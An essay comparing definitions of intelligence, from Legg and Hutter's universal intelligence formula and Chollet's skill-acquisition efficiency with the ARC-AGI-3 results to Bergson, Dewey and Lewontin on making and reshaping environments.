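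- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
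- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The limit on total reward determines how early success compares with late success. Suppose one agent gets 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and gets 1 in every later round. The first leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose how much the distant future should count, so they limited the total reward in each environment and let its timing vary from one environment to another.

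The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to critics who cite the No Free Lunch theorem, on which no method beats any other when all problems count equally. They favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents expect simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

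Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight, and scores almost nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats that action.

### A toy case

Suppose only three environments existed, one of them a maze, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. (Real environments would need far longer programs.) A specialist solves the maze perfectly and fails in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

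| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Market | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

The generalist wins narrowly. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze might need only 1 bit instead of 2, which raises its weight to 0.5. If the other two stay the same, the specialist wins by 0.5 to 0.4125, though neither agent has changed.

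K is an exponent in the formula, so if the choice of language changes K by ten bits, an environment's weight changes by a factor of 1,024. Mathematicians who use this kind of complexity usually worry little about that choice. A program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so the choice changes K by at most the translator's length, which hardly matters for a description millions of bits long.

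Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of language can reorder agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple, but they had no elegant way to single out one language. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run will score close to the maximum in some suitably chosen language. Using the formula therefore still requires judgement, just as choosing the questions for an ordinary intelligence test does, because the choice of language decides how much each question counts. This undermines the claim that the measure is objective, but one can still accept the verbal definition that the formula was meant to make exact.

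### A measure that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, even if everyone agrees on a programming language. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. In the strict mathematical sense, a sequence is random if it has no pattern that any computer could exploit. Nobody can check for every such pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones and accept that they may miss some. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that followed a rule but still counted as random.

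A practical test would run an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replace K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Joel Veness built a test by sampling environments in this way in 2011, and it ranked several simple learning programs in a plausible order. So the incomputability of K seems a smaller problem than its dependence on the choice of programming language, which also affects any such test.

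### Part of intelligence, or a means to success?

An example with two doors shows why Legg and Hutter think their definition of intelligence requires adaptation without having to mention it. In each of ten rounds, an agent opens one door and earns 0.1 if it finds the prize. In one environment the prize is always on the left, and in another it is always on the right. An agent that always opens the left door earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent that starts on the left but switches after finding nothing earns 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to learn from experience to do well in both.

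If an arrow marked the correct door, an agent with a built-in rule to follow arrows would earn 1 in both environments without learning anything. It would score slightly higher than the learner under the goal definition, but Wang would give it no credit here because its experience never changes how it behaves. The goal definition therefore treats adaptation as a very common means to success, whereas Wang thinks intelligence consists of adaptation.

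Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, took the first view in his reply to Wang, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020). The reply defends the definition given by McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", without mentioning learning, change or a wide range of environments. In a conversation that AIhub published, Sutton's host suggested a longer account based on how many kinds of task an agent can handle. Sutton didn't reject it, but said that intelligence was simpler than that and repeated McCarthy's definition. Taken literally, the definition would make Deep Blue intelligent at chess.

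The essay *playing taboo with intelligence* raises an objection to this kind of definition. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more goals but would be no more intelligent. The essay therefore divides an agent's success by the resources it uses. McCarthy's definition doesn't need this step because it includes the word "computational", and money isn't computation. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't need it either, because it treats the agent, π, only as a rule for choosing actions, so a fortune would belong to the environment.

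The word "goal" is harder to define. A thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but few people would say that it wants anything. Sutton argues that whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is looking at it. A householder can usefully understand the thermostat by the temperature it brings about, while a repairman has to think about its parts, so for him it has no goal. Sutton concludes that a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Matuschak traces the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an earlier essay that Sutton wrote in 2016.

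This seems to imply that a machine could become less intelligent just because people had learned how it works. Wang had similarly complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a program does it by routine. Sutton could reply, fairly convincingly, that the mechanism isn't always the useful thing to think about, even when people know it. A programmer who has read every line of a chess program will still predict its next move more easily by looking for a strong one.

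Wang had already criticised McCarthy's approach in the paper Sutton was replying to. He called the conceptions of intelligence held by McCarthy and other founders of the field "intuitive but vague", and argued that this vagueness was partly why researchers don't agree on what AI research is trying to achieve. He also argued that nobody should define intelligence with words that are just as unclear, such as "mind" or "thinking". "Goal" may be one of those words if it depends on what an observer finds useful. But Wang can't easily do without it, because his own system has to choose which of its tasks to work on.

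### Time and computing power

Legg and Hutter disagree more sharply with Wang about limited resources. Wang includes them in his definition, which Legg and Hutter think is either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent because they had plenty of computing power. And if a rat had human abilities, no one would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

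The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by resources, as the essay about Bill Gates does, but a weaker one against Wang, who never proposed that. Legg and Hutter's agents take turns with their environment, which does not change until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a million years before each move scores as well as one that makes the same moves in a second. Wang's courier dispatcher would lose customers if she took too long to decide.

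AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the top score in their system. It weighs every possible environment against its experience and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could build it. It may still be useful as an ideal to compare real machines with, but it gives little idea of how an intelligent system copes when it can't consider everything.

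The goal definition can still account for these limits. The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* judges an agent only by whether its actions suit its goals and its "perceptual and computational limitations". It also describes an intelligent agent as one that learns from experience, which is much of Wang's concern, but it counts two agents as equally good if both have the same effect in the world.

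### An agent that already knows enough

Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, test Wang's definition on an agent they call the Resilient Expert. It has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it is ready for every problem it meets. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, by the sun, by the polarisation of light on overcast days, and by tracking its own speed and direction. They think an agent could be this well prepared in everything it does and still be intelligent, though it would never have to work with insufficient knowledge.

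The bee is a weak example because it has learned the landmarks it remembers. An experienced harbour pilot doesn't settle the matter either. She may not have met an unfamiliar current in ten years, but she would work out a new route if a storm moved a sandbank, and Wang's definition concerns what a system can do.

A better test case is a machine that leaves the factory with everything the pilot knows and cannot learn anything more. Wang would call its skill instinct, but Legg and Hutter would also give it a low score because, like Deep Blue, it would be useless in nearly every other environment. The two definitions lead to clearly different judgments only if the machine is built to handle an enormous range of environments. Legg and Hutter would then rank it very high, while Wang would still call its skill instinct.

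Ordinary usage probably fits Legg and Hutter's definition better. If a machine could give excellent advice on medicine, law and engineering, most people would call it intelligent without asking whether it had learned anything since it was built. But designers can't foresee everything such a machine would meet, so one that succeeds very broadly will almost certainly have to adapt. The two definitions should therefore give similar rankings for most real systems.

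Crosby and Shevlin also describe a Fragile Genius, a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. They use him as a counterexample to Wang's definition, since he copes badly with uncertainty. He is an equal problem for Legg and Hutter's definition, because he does one complex thing superbly and most simple things badly. McCarthy's shorter definition fits him better, since it doesn't require breadth.

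### Judging by behaviour

The philosopher Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, declines to choose between achieving goals and adapting. He wants a description of intelligence that scientists can apply equally to people, animals and machines, whatever goes on inside them, so he describes only behaviour. An intelligent system behaves, "often enough", in ways that have four features:

- general, or appropriate in many different circumstances;
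- flexible, changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, changing appropriately in light of past dealings with the world.

He compares these features to symptoms and doesn't claim they capture the essence of intelligence. In his view, Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo choose their moves rationally but are not intelligent, because they do only one thing. Bacteria and plants might qualify if they showed all four features often enough. He sees little point in lowering the standard to include them, since scientists can already say such organisms have cognition, a broader term for the processes by which a system takes in and uses information.

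All accounts of intelligence based on behaviour face an objection from the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of sensible answers. It would behave just like a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent, however wasteful, if it really worked in a vast range of environments. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a practical guide to recognising intelligence can still be useful if it fails in such a far-fetched case. His answer is more cautious, but it works only because he isn't offering a strict definition.

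His account is also less decisive about the factory-made pilot. The machine is goal-directed, and flexible within its harbour, but never adaptive. He doesn't say exactly how much of each feature is enough, and he expects borderline cases. That may be an advantage for a biologist comparing crows with octopuses, but it makes his account less useful than a formula for ranking two machines.

### Where the goals come from

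None of these versions of the goal definition specifies which goals an agent should have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom regards this as a strength. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning, or finding means to ends. A machine could be superb at this and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake.

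The choice of definition makes that claim easier to state, but doesn't prove it. If "intelligent" already meant "having sensible goals", a brilliant sand-counter would be a contradiction in terms, but whether someone could build a machine with that much skill and that goal would still be a factual question. Bostrom and Sternberg could likewise agree on every fact about a polluted river and still disagree about whether the polluter was intelligent. A company that poisons a river through careful and profitable planning is skilled at finding means to its ends, which makes it intelligent in Bostrom's sense, but Sternberg would call its behaviour unintelligent.

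People also change their goals, and often seem to use intelligence to do so. A student who wants to be a doctor may realise that she mainly wants to please her father, and that he would be happy with almost any career. The goal definition covers this easily, since medicine was a poor means to pleasing him. It explains less well how she uses intelligence when she asks whether pleasing him matters so much.

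Legg and Hutter's formula can't score an answer to that question, because the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment and hands out rewards. They don't give the agent control of the rewards, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. That is a sensible precaution in a formula, but people have some say in what they find rewarding. If a banker gives up his career to keep goats, the formula can score how skilfully he pursues whichever life the environment rewards, but not whether he chose well.

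## The case for defining intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula scores how well an agent performs, regardless of how it became that good. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that developers can make a machine skilled at almost any task by building in the answers or by supplying so much practice that it rarely meets anything unfamiliar. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

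### How to buy skill

Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and responds the same way. The program can barely cope with novelty, and more data doesn't improve that ability. But with enough recorded play it could do well at any video game, because every position would eventually resemble a stored one.

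OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

Such results are easy to misread because skill is a good sign of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other things. With Deep Blue, the engineers did most of the learning. Chollet makes this point in response to the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. He thinks the complaint confuses the intelligence that went into making the program with the program itself.

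### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet defines "efficiently" precisely with three quantities that, like Legg and Hutter's complexity, depend on the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that performs some task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

- Priors are the share of that program that the system has, in effect, before it starts to practise. If its starting state supplies 200 of the 1,000 bits, its priors are 0.2. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task doesn't count.
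- Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers, added up over every step and divided by the same 1,000 bits. A repeated lesson adds nothing for a learner who took it in the first time, but it counts again for one who didn't.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing if one has only the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. It is zero if practice covers everything the test will demand.

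For each task, the system then earns

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over the courses of practice it might go through and over all the tasks in question. "Value" is how much the tester cares about the task.

Two learners can reach the same score and differ greatly on this measure. Suppose both start with priors of 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner needs ten lessons, each with 80 bits that are new to it, so its experience is 800 bits, or 0.8. The slow learner needs a hundred lessons, each with an average of 40 bits that it hasn't yet absorbed, so its experience is 4,000 bits, or 4. With value and skill set at 1, the fast learner's intelligence measures 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 and the slow learner's measures 0.5 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.12. The fast learner is therefore about four times as intelligent at this task. If it took the other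 ninety lessons as well, its result would not change, because they contain nothing new to it.

Under Chollet's definition, an automated harbour pilot built with all the knowledge it will ever need gets no credit for intelligence. Its starting state already contains the solution, so the task has no generalization difficulty for it. Chollet agrees with Wang on this point and disagrees with Legg and Hutter.

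Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. The quantities also depend on the choice of programming language. Chollet advises testers to avoid the calculation and instead choose tasks that people and machines approach with similar prior knowledge, limit the practice, and see which need less of it. He doubts that anyone can say what it would mean to be good at everything, so he gives up on a universal scale and wants to compare machines with humans on tasks that matter to humans.

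A more basic worry is that learning is only part of what people mean by intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. An elderly doctor may take longer than her grandson to learn a new phone but immediately diagnose a patient who has puzzled everyone else. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to handle new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on accumulated knowledge, and they usually count both. Chollet's definition covers the fluid kind. He says that other definitions may be valid and that his purpose is to give AI research a useful target. Carnap likewise thought people should choose definitions for their usefulness.

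### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so remembered answers don't help. The puzzles require only the knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and a little counting and geometry.

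Eventually developers could produce skill at this too through extensive training. A model can invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

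ARC Prize announced the third test, a set of games, on 25 March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes, nobody tells the player what the shapes represent, what the keys do or what completes a level.

So the player has to start by pressing keys and watching what happens. If one key shifts a small square to the left, the square may be the player's own piece. From such clues the player forms an idea of the rules, guesses what winning would look like, and plans how to get there. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add new ones. *VISTA* (2026) points out that players therefore have to keep using what they have learned while continuing to revise it. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

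Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard. To score a machine on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions taken by a roughly average person who completed it by the number the machine took, then squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

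### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical human, so even the least efficient completion of a level earns about 4%. A score of 0.5% therefore means the model left most levels unfinished.

The scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's page *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's September model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both presumably on the adapted setup.

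| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | | 100% |

Because of the squaring, 62.7% is better than it looks. A machine that completed every level but took 25% more actions than the human did would score only 64%.

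The setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets long. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. Inadequate notes apparently caused much of what looked like a failure to learn the games.

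Whether the adapted setup is fair was disputed over the summer. OpenAI pointed out in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers tune their software to each model instead of using a deliberately generic setup. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but rules out software made to solve it. That seems the right place to draw the line, since human players don't lose their memory between moves.

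The foundation had good reason to rule out custom software. When it hired researchers to write such software for a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The gain came from the researchers' insight, which didn't transfer.

### What the scores show

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after machines could finish the games. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, suggested in 2026 that language models are not intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun cited a paraphrase of Piaget that defines intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". A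 game that comes without rules or a goal is a very clear case of not knowing, and the best models now handle such games well.

In Chollet's terms, however, counting actions measures a system's experience but not its priors. The private games were deliberately made different from the 25 public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for, but developers could still have trained their models on thousands of other games that come without instructions. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the score came from such preparation.

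The result is still meaningful, because human players also start with prior knowledge. A speaker on a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, made this point about an older comparison. People used to compare how much an MIT student and an untrained network could learn from a few examples, and concluded that brains learn far more efficiently. The gap is much smaller when the student competes with a large language model on a new task, because both have already had extensive training.

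Counting actions is also only one way to measure efficiency. The foundation chose to count moves but not the thinking behind them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried. The energy their brains used cost even less. In 2019, Chollet acknowledged that one could measure efficiency in computing power, energy or risk instead of information, and the choice can change how people and machines rank.

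ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games are small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas a new job seldom has either.

### Learning that lasts

A new job also lasts longer than a game. An employee who figures out the filing system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, but a language model with frozen weights usually wouldn't. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers can't simply let the weights keep changing. A network spreads what it knows across the same weights, so adjusting them for a new lesson can erase earlier lessons, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex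 changes slowly.

Continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge without losing existing knowledge, was a well-known gap in AI at the start of 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called it a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" within the year.

Later work gives Douglas some support. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on models that predict when machines at Bosch, an engineering company, will need maintenance. Over five years the models had to learn 25 product configurations one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, which remained in use. Storing all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch was often impractical. The continual methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared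 with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. But these models do one job, so their success is little evidence about whether a general assistant could learn its employer's business in the same way.

General models more often avoid the problem by writing things down. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 scored 100 on the 25 public games. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The public games are easier than the private ones, and reading a manual for a game is very different from discovering its rules. Still, the knowledge outlasted the session and passed to a different model, much as human knowledge passes through culture. This approach is limited because the writer has to know what is worth recording, and much skill is hard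 to put into words.

Chollet's definition doesn't require lasting learning. For simplicity, he has the learner start each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says the formula could be extended. Leaving out lasting learning fits how people talk about intelligence. Some patients with brain damage can't form lasting new memories but still reason well and score normally on intelligence tests. They are still intelligent, even though they have lost much of their ability to build on that intelligence. A model that learns a strange game in fifty moves and then forgets it is in a similar position, although an employer may care more about the forgetting than the intelligence.

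### Humans as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv want to make learning the target of the whole field. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

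They object that people define the "general" in AGI by pointing to humans, who are not general. Evolution equipped humans for what mattered to their survival, such as walking and planning, and people don't notice what they lack because they can't imagine having it. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only for a human. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says more bluntly that a $30 gadget can beat you.

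Chollet's route-finding example is better evidence that people are specialised than chess, where losing to a machine shows only that they are limited. Given a modest number of dots on a page, people quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very crude rule of always going next to the farthest dot. The two tasks look much alike, but only the first resembles finding one's way around, which human ancestors had to do. People also solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

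The paper then argues from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. By this theorem, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and someone has to predict the third day from the first two. One method predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on the second day, and another predicts that it will change. Each method is right in exactly four of the eight possible three-day histories, because the lamp can be either on or off on the third day whatever happened on the first two.

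Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no single method can be best at everything, and that a definition requiring ability at every possible task sets an impossible goal. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over endlessly many. So they expect specialized systems to do better, as AlphaFold did at predicting the shapes of proteins, and they say that different AI systems should handle protein folding and laundry.

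The theorem supports much less than this. It holds only if every possible problem counts equally, and, as Chollet points out, the problems that arise in a universe with regular laws are far from an even sample. For example, lamps usually stay as they were. A method that exploits such regularities can do well at a very wide range of real tasks, and the theorem doesn't show whether one broad system or many narrow ones will exploit them better. Nor does it undermine Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simple environments more weight. The paper objects that no machine could do well in all of those environments, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

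The argument about resources is more serious, though it depends on how much tasks have in common. Learning one task can interfere with learning another, as the paper says, but it can also help. The models that now do so well on ARC-AGI-3 are general-purpose.

### Hassabis, Musk and the authors' answer

The dispute became public in December 2025, two months before the paper, when LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human generality is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that No Free Lunch is a real constraint in the sense that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain is approximately a Turing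 machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in principle it could learn anything computable. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

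Both sides overstate their case. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish general intelligence, because a cheap microchip with enough memory is just as close to being a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. The chip can run any program someone gives it, but intelligence depends on whether a system can find the right program from experience in a reasonable time.

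The "tiny sliver" is a poor measure of human limits too. The number of possible rules that give a yes or no answer to each set of responses to 20 yes-or-no questions has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of about a million answers, so failing to learn them isn't a specifically human limitation, because no mind or machine could do so without memorising every entry. Human limits are better judged on problems that have some pattern to find. People can solve a wide range of these, but with real gaps, which is roughly what Chollet meant when he called human intelligence general "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that phrase a contradiction in terms, but it seems no more contradictory than calling a shop a general store when it doesn't sell everything.

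They recommend specialisation, but their own target is very broad. A system that could learn to beat humans at anything humans do would be general by most people's standards, whatever it specialised in at any given time. They also require the extra tasks to have "utility" but leave others to define it, so two testers could rank the same machines differently.

More important for a definition of intelligence, they measure adaptation by speed, which can also be bought. OpenAI Five learned quickly in calendar time, but it needed 45,000 years' worth of play, so it was a very slow learner by Chollet's measure, which takes account of experience. A company that needs a protein model by a deadline has no reason to care how much experience the model required.

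## The case that intelligence changes the environment

Learning, however fast, changes the learner, whereas lighting a fire, building a house or digging a canal changes the environment. When a family moves somewhere cold, their bodies adjust a little over the first weeks, but mostly they heat the house. If the heating works, nobody inside has to change at all. Critics of the adaptation definition think human intelligence shows mainly in actions like heating the house, which make the environment fit the people and so look like the opposite of adaptation.

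### Tools to make tools

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson defined intelligence as the ability to make artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and to keep varying what one makes. He recalled a dispute over whether some flints from a quarry at Moulin-Quignon, in northern France, were hatchets or had broken by accident. Nobody doubted that if they were hatchets, an intelligent being had made them. Bergson thought our species should be called *Homo faber*, man the maker.

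Bergson thought that animals have tools too, but that the tools are parts of their bodies and instinct is the ability to use them. A mole's paw digs very well, repairs itself and needs no thought, but it can't become anything else unless the species changes. A spade is clumsier and someone has to make it, but the same person can make a bucket next. Bergson thought the two methods were about equally good at first, and that artificial tools gained an advantage only once people used them to make other tools.

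This test separates human builders from most animal builders, but not sharply. Bergson credited honeybees with some intelligence because they invent new arrangements when they have to build in the open air. But making things takes hands as well as a mind. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, point out that early human ancestors walked on two legs, which left their hands free to specialise in the grip needed for pounding and chipping stone. A test of manufacture therefore partly measures anatomy, since a dolphin has no hands to hold a flint.

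Bergson also saw making things as compatible with fitting the environment. In the introduction to *Creative Evolution*, he describes the intellect as meant to secure "the perfect fitting of our body to its environment".

### Getting used to a city, watering a desert

The American philosopher John Dewey argued that adaptation is as much a matter of fitting the environment to our activities as of fitting our activities to the environment. In "Education as Growth", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he objected to thinking of adjustment as mere conformity, like wax taking the shape of a seal. A newcomer to a strange city reacts to far too much at first and gradually stops noticing most of it, which Dewey called habituation. He thought it was useful because nobody can change a whole environment at once, and taking most of the city for granted leaves people free to work on the parts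 they want to change.

Dewey's main example is a desert plain. One people lives there by putting up with the conditions. Another arrives, irrigates the land, searches the world for plants that will grow there, and breeds better ones. Dewey ranked the second people above the first, and in *The Need for a Recovery of Philosophy* (1917) he argued more generally that the "higher" a form of life is, the more it arranges its surroundings to suit itself.

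The argument is weakest where it ranks changing an environment above adapting to it, because how much people change a place is a poor measure of how intelligently they deal with it. People who live in a desert without irrigation adapt actively, since they have to know where water collects, which plants store it and when to move on. Irrigation can also leave so much salt in the soil that crops stop growing.

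Dewey's argument is stronger on what happens after a change. In *Logic* (1938), he describes inquiry as starting when something upsets a settled way of acting. He argues that inquiry always alters the surroundings, if only because someone turns their head to see better, and that solving one problem creates the conditions for others. Farmers who irrigate a desert, for example, then have to share the water and drain off the salt. Bergson had similarly remarked that each need a tool satisfies creates a new one.

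### Lewontin's lock and key

Bergson and Dewey were mainly interested in minds, but the American geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983) that every organism makes its environment. He was attacking the view that natural selection shapes organisms to fit a preexisting environment, as a key is filed to fit a lock.

One objection to the view that organisms adapt to existing niches is that nobody can describe a niche before an organism occupies it. We can imagine endless ways of living that no species has taken up. No snake grazes, for example, though plenty live in grass. When ecologists describe a bird's niche, they list what the bird eats, where it nests and how it courts, all of which are the bird's own activities.

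Lewontin also argued that the lock changes as the key does. Beavers flood valleys. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings can't grow beneath them, and hardwoods take over. An animal that stores fat evens out its food supply, so the same seasons are less changeable for it than for an animal that can't. He put the contrast in two pairs of equations, where O is the organism, E the environment and d/dt means the rate of change. In the picture he rejected,

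dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E),

so the environment shapes the organism but changes only by its own laws. He replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E),

which makes the organism one of the causes of environmental change.

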